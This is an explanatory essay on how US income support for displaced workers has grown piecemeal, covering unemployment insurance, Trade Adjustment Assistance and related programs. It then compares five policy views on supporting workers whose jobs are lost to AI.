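# How income support for displaced workers has arrived piecemeal and under other labels, and what that suggests for job losses caused by AI

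## Who displaced workers are, what they lose and what they can claim

A displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because the employer closes, moves or no longer needs the work done. Several programs in the United States can pay such a person, but the country has never had one lasting program to replace the income from a permanently lost job. The closest is unemployment insurance (UI), the joint federal and state system that pays part of former wages for a limited time after a layoff. The others have different names and purposes, and include aid for workers hurt by trade, a tax credit for low earners, a dividend from Alaska's oil wealth and pandemic relief. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened an old argument about whether these programs are enough, because employers might now cut jobs in many occupations at once.

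The official definition of displaced workers, given in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The underlying cause doesn't matter, so a factory worker displaced by imports and a call-center worker displaced by software both count.

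The Bureau focuses on people who had held their job for at least three years. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million of them lost their jobs, 746,000 more than in the previous survey period (2021 to 2023). A further 4.1 million people lost jobs they had held for less time. Only a minority of displaced workers fit the usual picture of a factory worker whose plant shut down. In the long-tenured group, 19% had worked in manufacturing, and 32.6% lost their jobs because their workplace closed or moved. The most common reason, at 44.4%, was an abolished position or shift.

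By January 2026, 66.1% of the 3.3 million displaced workers had work again, 18.3% were looking for it and 15.7% had left the labor force. Of those aged 25 to 54, 72.9% had found work, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Among people who moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier.

### How large the losses are and how long they last

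A survey of this kind compares a worker's new pay with their old pay, so it leaves out the raises they would have received if they had kept the old job. Economists need a comparison group to estimate those raises.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), a model for later studies, used administrative earnings records from Pennsylvania to compare long-serving workers who left shrinking firms around the early 1980s with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' long-term losses averaged about 25% of earnings a year, and were large even for people who found new jobs in similar firms.

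Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure lost earnings nationwide. They followed men aged 50 or younger who had at least three years in the job and lost it when an employer with 50 or more workers shrank by at least 30%. Over 20 years, with later years discounted at 5% a year, men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings. When unemployment was above 8%, they lost 2.8 years' worth. Losses were therefore about twice as large in a bad labor market, which matters for any forecast in which AI displaces many people at the same time.

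*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) compares workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who did not, using the same definitions in seven European countries. Five years later, the laid-off workers' earnings were about 10% lower in Scandinavia and about 30% lower in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Much of the gap came from people who never went back to work. Among those who did, daily wages were down by about 4% in Denmark and 17% in Spain, and a substantial part of that drop came from moving to employers that pay less for the same kind of worker.

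The 25% loss estimated in the Pennsylvania study is probably on the high side. The study compared displaced workers with people who stayed at one employer throughout, an unusually fortunate group, and Bertheau and colleagues find that this choice can double the estimated loss in European data. The losses last for years whichever comparison group is used.

A second limit is that Davis and von Wachter, like Bertheau's team, studied mass layoffs, so both samples leave out a large office that lets a dozen people go. Employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter point out that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial harm. The large losses fall on people who permanently lose a job they have held for years, and the word "displaced" is useful for describing that group.

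### What unemployment insurance pays

Congress created unemployment insurance (UI) in the Social Security Act of 1935. Each state runs its own program within federal guidelines and pays for it mainly with a tax on employers. Savings and family income do not affect a claim.

A state agency deciding an unemployment insurance claim first checks why the job ended. Layoffs qualify; quitting or getting fired for misconduct generally does not, and an employer can dispute the worker's account. The agency then checks the worker's earnings over a "base period", typically the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the job loss, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026). *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank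 of Minneapolis working paper, puts the minimum earnings required in 2023 at $130 in Hawaii and $8,103 in Arizona. The worker must also be available for work and keep looking for it while receiving payments.

Most states compute the weekly benefit from the worker's highest-earning quarter. A common formula is one twenty-sixth of that quarter's wages, which is half the average weekly pay because a quarter has thirteen weeks. In all but a few states, a cap then limits benefits even for workers earning well below a professional salary. The maximum for a worker without dependents ranges from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington, according to the Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

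Payments usually stop after 26 weeks because that is the most that the majority of states allow. The limit follows from the purpose, since UI's designers meant it to cover a temporary loss of income between jobs and, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* puts it, not to carry the economy through structural change. Money explains why some states stop sooner. Cramer and Nunn trace the cuts to the tax that finances UI, which in many states falls on a small slice of wages that does not rise with inflation. Florida taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. When a recession drains the fund, legislators must raise the tax or pay out less, and several chose to pay out less. In the 2000s nearly all states offered 26 weeks. By January 2026 fourteen had a lower maximum, going by the Department of Labor's table, and in Arkansas and Florida it was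 12. (Some states add weeks when unemployment is high, and Congress has done so in emergencies.)

An example shows how much the state matters. Suppose a worker in Texas earned $52,000 evenly over the base period, or $1,000 a week and $13,000 a quarter.

- **Weekly benefit.** Texas divides the best quarter's wages by 25. That gives $520, which is under the state's cap of $605.
- **Qualifying.** The worker needs wages in at least two quarters and total base-period wages of 37 times the weekly benefit, or $19,240. Both conditions hold.
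- **Total.** The limit is 27% of base-period wages ($14,040) or 26 weeks of benefits ($13,520), whichever is smaller.

This worker can draw $520 a week for 26 weeks. The replacement rate, the percentage of earnings that benefits replace, is 52%. If the worker had earned $13,000 in each of two quarters and nothing in the others, total benefits would fall to 27% of $26,000 and run out in the fourteenth week.

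In Florida the formula would give the same steady worker $500 a week, but the state caps benefits at $275 a week for 12 weeks. That comes to $3,300, about a quarter of the Texas figure. Benefit caps also leave better-paid workers with a smaller share of their wages. For someone who earned $104,000 a year, weekly benefits replace 30% of wages in Texas and 14% in Florida.

For a worker on $52,000, the lower of Davis and von Wachter's two estimates of lost earnings comes to $72,800. The full Texas benefit is less than a fifth of that, and the Florida benefit is less than a twentieth. The comparison is rough because their sample was men from larger employers, but it gives the right order of magnitude. UI ends when a new full-time job begins, however little that job pays, and much of the measured loss comes after that.

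### How many people it reaches

In 2025 only 28% of unemployed people received UI, from 52% in Minnesota to 8% in Florida, Chiarenza reports in *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?*, an article for the Federal Reserve's community development network. The unemployed include people who quit, people looking for a first job and people whose weeks of benefits have run out, and most of them were never eligible for UI. Cramer and Nunn estimate that about 46% of the unemployed were eligible in 2024, based on how their last job ended and how long they had been out of work.

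Not everyone who is eligible receives benefits. The St. Louis Fed estimates that take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, averaged between 44.6% and 88.3% from 1996 to 2016, depending on the state. Some people don't apply because they expect to be back at work soon. Others give up on the process. When Federal Reserve researchers telephoned state agencies, in 26 states they waited more than half an hour to reach a person or never reached one. Nearly two-thirds of people who had worked in the past year and did not apply believed, rightly or wrongly, that they were ineligible.

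Long-tenured workers who have just been laid off usually meet unemployment insurance's requirements on past earnings and reason for leaving. The limits on how much it pays and for how long are bigger problems for them. The average benefit was $492 a week in the year to July 2026, and 36% of claimants used up all their weeks (Department of Labor, 2026). According to Cramer and Nunn, the average unemployed person in 2024 had been out of work for 21.6 weeks, well past the point at which Florida stops paying.

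Other people affected by AI would get nothing. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* lists the self-employed (an estimated 16.5 million people in 2025), nearly all new entrants to the labor market, and many part-time workers with low earnings. Congress temporarily made many of these people eligible for benefits during the pandemic.

### Piecemeal, and under other labels

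Support for displaced workers is piecemeal because each program came from a separate decision, covers a separate group and left the earlier programs in place. It has come under other labels because most of these programs had a stated purpose other than replacing the income of people whose jobs had disappeared. A displaced worker may well receive money from one of them, but as someone who lost work to imports, a low earner, an Alaska resident or a member of the public in an emergency.

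Three concepts from political science help explain how such a collection of programs grows and shrinks. One is policy layering, which means adding new programs on top of old ones instead of replacing them. Eric Schickler developed the idea in *Disjointed Pluralism* (2001), a history of how the US Congress kept adding new rules and committees to old ones. Kathleen Thelen extended it to institutions in general.

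Policy drift occurs when a program loses reach because its rules stay fixed while conditions change. Jacob Hacker argued in a 2004 article on American social policy that programs can shrink this way without anyone voting to cut them. For example, some states held their maximum weekly UI benefit at the same dollar amount through the 2010s while prices rose, whereas Texas ties its cap to the state's average wage. Drift and deliberate cuts can also happen together. Cramer and Nunn find that the eligible share of the unemployed has fallen by 5.4 percentage points since 2000. They attribute 2.6 points to states reducing the number of weeks, which is a deliberate cut. Another 2.1 points come from changes in who the unemployed are, chiefly that more of them stay out of work for longer than the rules allow, which is drift.

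Policy feedback is the process by which a program creates its own supporters or opponents. E. E. Schattschneider described the idea in a 1935 book on tariffs ("new policies create a new politics"), and Paul Pierson turned it into a research program with a 1993 article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*. UI financing shows how feedback can work against a program. An employer's UI tax goes up when its former workers claim benefits, and Cramer and Nunn cite research finding that employers facing steeper tax increases appealed claims more often. Claimants draw benefits for about 16 weeks on average, so they have much less time or reason than employers to organize around the program.

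The four programs below are the main sources of income support for displaced workers outside ordinary unemployment insurance (UI). Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a form of adjustment assistance, which is aid reserved for workers whose job loss has a named cause. It depends on certification, an official finding that a group of layoffs had that cause. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is refundable, so the government pays out in cash any amount above the tax a person owes.

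| Program | Began | Stated purpose | Who gets paid | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 1962 | Help workers hurt by freer trade | Workers with a certified trade-related layoff | Closed to new applicants since 2022 |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | 1975 | Tax relief for low earners and a reward for work | Low earners, mostly those with children; nobody without earnings | In force |
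| Alaska Permanent Fund dividend | 1982 | Share the state's oil wealth with residents | Residents of at least a full calendar year, including children | In force; the legislature sets the amount |
| Pandemic payments | 2020 | Emergency relief | Most households below an income limit, plus larger and wider unemployment benefits | Ended in 2021 |

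## Five views of how support for workers displaced by AI should come

Most proposals for workers displaced by AI start from something the United States has already tried. Some people want to repair unemployment insurance. Others want a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI, and a third group wants a national dividend like Alaska's. A fourth would rather have the government pay for jobs, as it did in the 1930s, than support people while they are out of work. A fifth concludes from the history of such programs that no new ones should be added. Many people hold more than one of these views, often one for a mild shock and another for a severe one.

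### Repair the general programs

Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, writes in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* that "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," because so little is known about how AI will affect jobs. She recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist, because AI would do the work. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had subsidized radiologists' wages or training, the money would have gone to people who didn't need it. Gimbel thinks a program for programmers or recent graduates could go wrong in the same way.

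UI doesn't require policymakers to predict whom AI will affect. Its spending also rises without a vote when layoffs rise, so economists call it an automatic stabilizer. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone meant to cover basic needs, would require new rules on eligibility, delivery and oversight, and politicians would fight over each one. Gimbel concedes that UI needs work, since it struggled during the pandemic and still doesn't reach many people.

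She draws on the history of earlier machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that industrial robots lowered US employment between 1990 and 2007, but there was no mass unemployment in those years. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that automatic telephone exchanges harmed the operators who held the jobs at the time, while later cohorts went into other work. The operators are an awkward example for her because they are the kind of established workers whose losses continue long after UI stops.

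In *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, Evermore (2026) objects to policy layering. When Congress added three emergency programs to UI in March 2020, the state agencies that ran UI had to run those too, and nearly all their computer systems crashed. Federal guidance kept changing, and some people who had been paid correctly later got overpayment notices. Evermore considers the payments a great success, but objects that Congress put off repairing UI until a crisis, when it could only build on top of the existing system. A separate program for AI job losses would probably give the same agencies another set of rules to follow.

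Bipartisan commissions recommended most of the repairs she wants in 1980 and 1996, and Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet and Representative Don Beyer have put similar ideas in a bill. She would also rebuild the Employment Service, a federal and state job-placement agency that dates from 1933. Third Way, a centrist think tank, has a comparable plan with a national minimum benefit and automatic triggers that extend payments when layoffs spike.

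Some economists on the left doubt that AI needs a policy of its own. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute (2026) describe their level of alarm as "pretty low". They blame low pay and insecure work on employers' power over workers, which long predates AI, so they think the best "AI policy" would be better social insurance, easier union organizing and low unemployment. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, likewise thinks that boring, well-established social democratic programs will be enough. Bivens and Zipperer add that if AI destroyed jobs on an unprecedented scale, the gains would go to whoever owned it, and ownership would then have to change hands.

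One reader of Gimbel's essay argued that if AI removed most jobs, Congress would have to drop UI's time limit and its job-search rule. That would create a permanent class of people who qualified because of how their last job ended, while a student who never got a first job or a worker who had quit would get nothing. If Congress dropped that condition too, UI would become a UBI. This objection applies only if job losses are extreme, but the limits that Equitable Growth sees in UI matter in much milder cases too.

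### Create a program for workers displaced by AI

Unemployment insurance suits layoffs after which similar jobs come back. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* describes what happens when automation makes an entire industry obsolete and its workers can neither wait for a recovery nor move to similar jobs elsewhere. These workers need payments for longer and probably some retraining, and they may need a supplement if their new jobs pay less.

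President Kennedy made a fairness argument for TAA in 1962. If the country chose lower tariffs for the general good, he said, those hurt by the competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact" (PBS quotes the speech). The argument also works for AI, though the government has a smaller part in the decision, because it sets tariffs itself, whereas thousands of employers decide whether to use AI.

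The most developed design comes from Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu 2025) proposes two programs, since AI might cause either a short burst of unemployment or lasting joblessness. If unemployment is brief, AI Adjustment Insurance would support displaced workers' incomes and help them move to other sectors. It would provide longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one. If joblessness lasts, there would be few jobs to move into, and people would need a guaranteed income instead. For this, Marinescu proposes a Digital Dividend, a small payment to everyone funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce. Marinescu writes that research suggests generous support discourages work only a little, and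 that this concern matters less when there is little work available.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave this approach wide publicity. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine sets of ideas by how severe the economic disruption from AI is, and puts a TAA for AI displacement in the middle group, which is meant for measurable wage declines and job losses. It credits Marinescu, as well as Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, whose Automation Adjustment Assistance would begin at roughly TAA's old budget and grow or shrink with the number of people displaced.

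Support for this view is often tentative. The Century Foundation, writing about driverless vehicles and similar technologies, had already called TAA a "ready-made model" that needed improvements. Manning's brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, recommends exploring how a program could work. Anthropic said the ideas in its 2025 paper were not necessarily its own positions. In its own framework, published eight months later (Anthropic 2026), the leading proposal for unemployment of around 10% is to expand UI. Aid for particular sectors is now an additional measure, and the company wants investment accounts for every American to start right away, since they take years to grow.

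Support is difficult to design because someone has to certify why a job was lost. Monica Prasad, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, asks in the Niskanen Center's *We know how to prepare for the AI shock* how anyone decided whether a plant closed because of imports or because the company was already weak. The same problem arises when a firm buys AI software, loses a big customer and then lays off forty people. The politics may also be hard. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, expect frightened voters to reject slightly improved versions of programs that workers already saw fail against globalization.

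### Pay everyone from a stake in AI

Both approaches above assume that job loss affects a minority of workers. The case for paying everyone starts from the worry that AI will move a large share of national income from wages to the owners of capital. Anthropic points out that because the US taxes labor much more heavily than capital, the government would then collect a shrinking share of a growing economy just as more people needed support. If the public owned part of the AI companies, its income would rise with their profits.

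Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress, told Semafor that the public should, on moral grounds, share AI companies' gains because the companies built their products from the public's data and ideas. He also argued, on practical grounds, that since AI executives say they intend to replace human labor, the government should take out an "insurance policy" before a few companies capture the value, which would be harder to recover afterwards. His AI Dividend would pay out only after preset economic triggers were met.

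By early June 2026, the idea of giving the public a stake in AI had backers who agree on little else. OpenAI had proposed a national public wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund), with AI companies supplying some of the initial money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once paid for a study that gave people $1,000 a month, but he now says cash won't be enough and wants every American to hold a share in what AI produces. Donald Trump said he was exploring federal equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that "pieces could be given to the American public". Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms and put the proceeds in a public fund. Elon Musk would instead have the government send checks.

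Saunders collects most of these statements in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, published in a newsletter on AI and politics, and doubts that they add up to an agreement. He reads the left as wanting a fund that pays for health care, housing and child care, and the right as wanting Alaska's model, which sends each resident a check and needs no new agency. The choice matters to displaced workers because only the Alaskan model would pay them cash, though it would pay the same amount to people who kept their jobs.

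The standard objection to universal payments is their cost. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. Marinescu avoids that problem by starting small, but a small payment replaces very little of a lost salary. Leicht and Ball make the less familiar objection that a stake in the AI developers pays off only if the developers end up with the profits, which could just as well go to chip makers or to ordinary companies that use AI. They would raise the corporate income tax instead, because it collects money from whichever companies make the profits. Saunders's own worry is that the government would have conflicts of interest if it regulated the AI companies, bought from them and owned part of them.

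### Tie support to work

People who want support to come through work tend to begin with public opinion. In polling by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research, 54% of Americans wanted the response to AI unemployment to be "creating good-paying jobs" and 17% wanted "direct income support", as Bruenig reports. He thinks the question was a poor one. The word "good-paying" also makes the first answer more appealing. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, cites the New Deal as a precedent in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. He writes that Franklin Roosevelt's officials preferred jobs to unconditional payments even where payments were more efficient, partly because they expected the public to support a program built on work.

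Supporters of this view disagree about who should provide the jobs. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants the government to do it. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) models his proposal on the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that put millions of people to work on roads, buildings and the arts. A tax on AI use would pay for the jobs, and its rate would rise or fall so that the government created jobs as fast as AI removed them. He argues that training alone would do little to help workers in mass unemployment.

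Sperling has a similar idea with more detail about the work. He counts 8 million students in schools without a counselor, and about 1.5 million skilled workers to assist the 8 to 16 million Americans with conditions such as autism or cerebral palsy. By his figures, 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year, at most half as much as the best-known UBI plans. He assumes that displaced accountants and programmers would want to be carers and would be good at it.

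Leicht and Ball would leave hiring to private firms and are mainly concerned about young workers. A company may stop recruiting juniors because it expects AI to improve faster than it actually will. This is sensible for one company, which can hire later, but if thousands do the same, a whole cohort misses out on entry-level jobs and nobody learns what junior staff are useful for once AI is everywhere. Leicht and Ball would therefore subsidize these jobs. In the simplest version, an employer could deduct half of a new worker's wage from its taxable income, with the share dropping by ten percentage points a year over five years. The program would end after perhaps a decade.

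The subsidy is smaller than it sounds. Employers can already deduct wages as a business cost, so it must mean an extra deduction. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, an extra deduction of half a $60,000 wage saves the employer $6,300 in the first year and $18,900 over five years. A company without taxable profit gets nothing right away. A first-year saving of about a tenth of the wage might change some hiring decisions, but it would not do much for a job that AI can do at a fraction of the cost. The plan also does little for an established worker of 50 who has just lost a job. Leicht and Ball concede that employers might game it. They oppose both job guarantees and taxes on AI use because they think these would slow the reorganization that companies need, whereas Casar sees slower adoption as an advantage.

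Prasad prefers apprenticeships, in which employers pay workers while training them. Older workers with a family to support can afford this where they couldn't afford full-time study, and the job is there from the start, so nobody has to guess which skills will be in demand. Employers bear most of the cost, whereas earlier plans to retrain everyone failed because they were too expensive. Both parties like the idea, and the number of registered apprenticeships has risen 75% in ten years, under both Trump and Biden. But workers whom no employer takes on get neither the training nor the pay, and Prasad admits that apprenticeships work best when jobs exist and people have trained for the wrong ones.

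### Add little or nothing

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and Phil Gramm argue that programs to ease workers into new jobs have done little for those workers and have raised costs for everyone else. Solon is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and Gramm is a former Republican senator from Texas. They rely on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which new technology makes a country richer by freeing workers and capital for better uses. The gain is larger when workers and capital move quickly. In their view, the United States has grown rich partly because it has been good at this, and a bigger safety net could leave millions idle.

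City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* gives more evidence for this position. It says that small cash programs reduce work a little and large ones reduce it more, whereas the welfare reform of the 1990s sent millions of single mothers to work. It concludes that an AI-funded basic income would help create the jobless class its supporters fear. It also argues that the white-collar workers most at risk can switch jobs most easily, so the better course is to remove rules that make workers expensive to hire or stop them from changing occupation, and to offer some retraining. Bourne adds that no one should design a costly entitlement for mass unemployment that hasn't happened.

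This argument has two problems. First, the effect of income support on work depends on the program. Anthropic cites research finding that longer unemployment benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, and City Journal itself credits the EITC, also a government transfer, with drawing single mothers into jobs. Second, displaced Americans have not moved quickly to better work. The men in Davis and von Wachter's study had long-lasting losses, with only modest public help that might have slowed their move to new jobs. That doesn't prove that more help would have reduced the losses. Gramm and Solon may be right on this point, and only evidence about particular programs can settle it.

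### Before the shock or after it

Prasad draws two conflicting lessons from TAA. Aid should not depend on the cause of a layoff, because nobody can establish the cause reliably, but programs open to everyone never get through Congress. Richard Nixon tried in the 1970s to extend training to all workers who needed it, but could not find a version that was generous enough for progressives and still acceptable to conservatives. Robert Reich pushed Bill Clinton in the same direction until Clinton's health care plan failed and his attention turned to the deficit. Barack Obama proposed universal training in 2012, but automatic budget cuts ended the plan. Timing is also an obstacle, because such a program looks unaffordable in a recession and unnecessary in a boom. European countries had a rare opportunity just after the Second World War, when their economies were booming and people still remembered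 the Depression.

Prasad therefore considers a moderate shock more dangerous than a severe one. Very high unemployment would make taxes on top incomes and large new programs politically possible. A smaller loss, concentrated in certain places and occupations, would do lasting damage without creating enough political support to repair it. Between 1979 and 2019, the US gained 60 million jobs overall but lost 7 million in manufacturing, and that loss was enough to hollow out communities and feed political extremism. She imagines a white-collar Rust Belt, which she calls the "Hoodie Belt". An interview in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* contains much the same forecast of a "messy middle" of partial automation that is painful but narrow.

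Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks it is too early to settle the terms. His May 2026 essay for Free Systems, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, argues that lasting settlements come out of conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from rivals who promised more, such as Huey Long and the Townsend movement for old-age pensions. A plan that AI companies offer before the people affected have organized is closer to an opening bid than to a contract. Nobody yet knows what losses there will be to compensate, either. Hall guesses that a real backlash will begin when unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI, though he admits that the number is arbitrary. Until then, he wants AI companies to publish data on how people use their products, help build measures of displacement, and commit to sharing profits only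 if unemployment reaches an agreed level.

He argues partly from history that the US has built no major economic policy in modern times ahead of the disruption it was meant to address. TAA is a counterexample. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts that lawmakers set up the program because they expected trade to displace workers, and that Kennedy made his case for it while proposing the tariff cuts. TAA also shows a drawback of legislating early. According to Prasad, the criteria were so strict that the program helped no workers in its first seven years, and Congress loosened them only in 1974.

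Hall could reply that TAA was never major, and that it fits his other claim. Prasad describes it as what labor unions received for supporting freer trade, so it did come out of a bargain with an organized group. Workers exposed to AI have no comparable organization, apart from those already in unions. Saunders offers a counterexample in Otto von Bismarck, who gave Germany social insurance in the 1880s to weaken the socialists. No one forced him to, and the insurance lasted. Saunders thinks it lasted because Bismarck's state was strong enough to make the industrialists pay, whereas the companies that would have to pay for AI support are helping to write the plan.

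The choice between before and after is also hard to apply to UI, which Congress created in response to the Depression but which has been in place ahead of every recession since. In 1970 Congress added Extended Benefits, which lengthens UI when a state's unemployment is high. Its triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions on top of it. But it is a standing law with an automatic trigger, which is close to what Hall is asking for.

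Advance action is possible, though the record is discouraging. The repairs to UI that Evermore wants have had bipartisan backing on paper since 1980 but have still not been made, despite several booms. Leicht and Ball allow for this and aim only to design the junior subsidy now and keep it "on the shelf", because politicians in a crisis use whatever is ready. Hall agrees, but thinks the ideas now ready are mostly bad ones, such as bans on data centers. Casar and Sperling would rather act straight away, and Casar says he would rather be ready for a jobs crisis that never comes than be unprepared for one. Hall wrote in May that no bill yet dealt with displacement on the scale the companies predict. Within weeks, Casar published his plan and Sanders introduced his, without waiting for the unemployment figures to show job losses.

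Automatic triggers would help least in the case Prasad fears, though they seem to avoid the whole dispute by letting Congress pass the law early and pay nothing until a statistic crossed a set level. In a labor force of about 170 million, a two-point rise in unemployment means about 3.4 million more people out of work at once. Almost that many long-tenured workers lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025, but most had work again by early 2026 and no longer counted as unemployed, whatever their new job paid. Anthropic, which would use unemployment as its main trigger, recognizes the problem and wants governments to watch wages and labor force participation too. That would help, but a national average can look healthy while particular towns and occupations do badly.

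### Where the views part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether work matters for its own sake, and no study will resolve it. Much of the rest turns on matters that evidence can bear on:

- **How large and how lasting will the job losses be?** AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) describes one camp that expects another gradual reallocation of labor and another that expects automation to hollow out the working class within a decade. Gimbel's case is strongest if the first is right, and the case for paying everyone is strongest if the second is.
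- **Can officials tell which layoffs AI caused, and quickly enough to help?** A separate program for AI-displaced workers depends on it. UI doesn't, and neither does a dividend.
- **Do training, wage insurance and subsidized work leave people earning more than they otherwise would?** Prasad, Marinescu and Sperling need at least one of them to succeed. Gramm and Solon say the past efforts did little.
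- **How much do payments reduce work,** and does the answer change when jobs are scarce?
- **Can a public fund pay enough to matter to someone who has lost a salary,** and will politicians leave it alone?
- **Does aid that Congress passes in an emergency arrive in time, and does any of it last?** Hall's preference for waiting is much safer if it does.
- **Will voters back a program more readily because of what it is called or whom it pays?** Casar and Sperling are counting on the appeal of work, and Trump on the appeal of ownership.

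## Whether aid tied to one cause of job loss reaches the right people

The United States has already run the kind of program that Marinescu and others want for AI, but for jobs lost to imports. For sixty years, officials running Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) decided which layoffs trade had caused. The main objection to tying aid to one cause is older than the program. In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, asked a federal commission on foreign economic policy to back temporary aid for workers, companies and towns that lost out when the government lowered tariffs. He argued that the government had a particular duty to people its own decisions had put out of work. The commission voted him down 16 to 1. Its members found the idea interesting in theory but too narrow, because it would not help people who lost their jobs for other reasons (Hornbeck 2013, *Trade Adjustment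 Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy*).

### Sixty years of bargains

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, put a similar idea into a bill later that year, but it didn't pass. It became law once he was president and needed the unions' support. In his 1962 trade bill, he asked Congress for unusually wide powers to cut tariffs, and the unions got TAA in return. Republicans and some conservative Democrats in the House objected to special treatment for one group of the unemployed and wanted a separate vote on TAA. The House debated the bill under a rule that allowed no amendments, so members who wanted the tariff cuts had to accept TAA too. The program was generous on paper. Together with unemployment insurance (UI), it could pay up to 75% of a worker's old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks of allowances for people in training.

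No petition for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) succeeded until November 1969. Workers had to show the Tariff Commission that competing imports had risen, that tariff cuts were the major cause of the rise, and that the rise was the major cause of their layoffs. "Major" meant larger than all other causes combined. Equitable Growth counts 26 failed applications before the first success, while Hornbeck counts 18, six of them from workers. Equitable Growth blames the wording of the law, the commission's even stricter reading of it, and apparent neglect by the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses. The commission later became more lenient, but union leaders had begun to call TAA "burial insurance", and in the early 1970s the AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, came out against it.

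Richard Nixon then proposed replacing the special income support with better support for everyone. Nixon (1973) wrote in *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Trade Reform Legislation*, "All displaced workers are entitled to adequate assistance while they seek new employment." He proposed federal minimum benefit levels for every state's UI program that would apply "whatever the cause" of the unemployment. Workers displaced by imports would get benefits at those levels immediately, under an easier eligibility test, until the new standards covered everybody. Their additional training, job-search and relocation aid would be permanent.

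Hornbeck writes that the bill "effectively gutted" TAA, and it would have ended the program's extra payments. But it also offered something to the much larger number of people who had lost jobs for other reasons. In September Nixon was still asking Congress to pass the UI half of the plan. Congress never enacted the minimum benefit levels, which is why Mississippi can cap benefits at $235 a week today.

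But Congress kept the easier test for trade cases and loosened it further. Under the Trade Act of 1974, imports only had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The act also raised benefits and put the Labor Department in charge of decisions about workers, with 60 days to make each one. TAA was again part of a trade bargain, since the same law gave presidents a faster way to get trade agreements through Congress. Between 1975 and 1981, officials certified 1.3 million workers.

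More than half of them qualified in 1980 alone, when the car industry was shedding jobs. The cost worried even Jimmy Carter, who generally supported the program. In 1981 Ronald Reagan and Congress cut $2.6 billion from it, and critics pointed to a government audit that had questioned whether TAA helped people adjust or just paid them more. The Reagan administration also took a harder line on petitions, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. The mix of petitions may have changed too, but imports were still displacing workers then. Applications also collapsed, and one expert thought many workers had wrongly concluded that the program no longer existed.

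For the next three decades TAA grew mainly when a president wanted a trade deal. When Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, it added a program for workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002 Democrats would not renew George W. Bush's trade negotiating powers without an extension of TAA, and the resulting law covered workers at some supplier firms and helped pay for health insurance. The main exception was the 2009 expansion, which came in a recession stimulus law. It made service workers eligible and lengthened income support to up to two and a half years for people in training. Officials certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980. In 2011 renewing TAA was again a condition for passing trade agreements, with Colombia, Panama and South Korea.

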